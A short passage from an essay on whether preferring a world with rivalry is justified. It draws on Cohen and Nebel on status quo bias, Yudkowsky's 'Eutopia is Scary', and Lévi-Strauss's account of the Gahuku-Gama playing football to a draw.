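Cohen's argument also complicates the test. If people have a special reason to keep valuable things that already exist, they can consistently refuse to give up chess while seeing no need to invent it if it did not exist. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that some of what looks like status quo bias may be rational for this reason. That is plausible for a chess club with a century of history, but much less so for a mug that a student has owned for ten minutes. Someone who defends rivalry in general should ask which of these attachments theirs resembles.

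Disgust at a peaceful future isn't good evidence that it would be bad. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. If a world without contests repels us, we may be reacting as Franklin would or noticing a real loss, and we can't tell which from the feeling alone.

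Claude Lévi-Strauss reported in *The Savage Mind* (1962) that the Gahuku-Gama of New Guinea had learned football, but would play for several days, as many matches as it took for the two sides to finish level. They had fought their neighbours for generations, so their example can't show what people without rivalry would choose. But when they were free to decide which parts of the game to adopt, they kept the opposing sides and the effort to score, and dropped the division into winners and losers.
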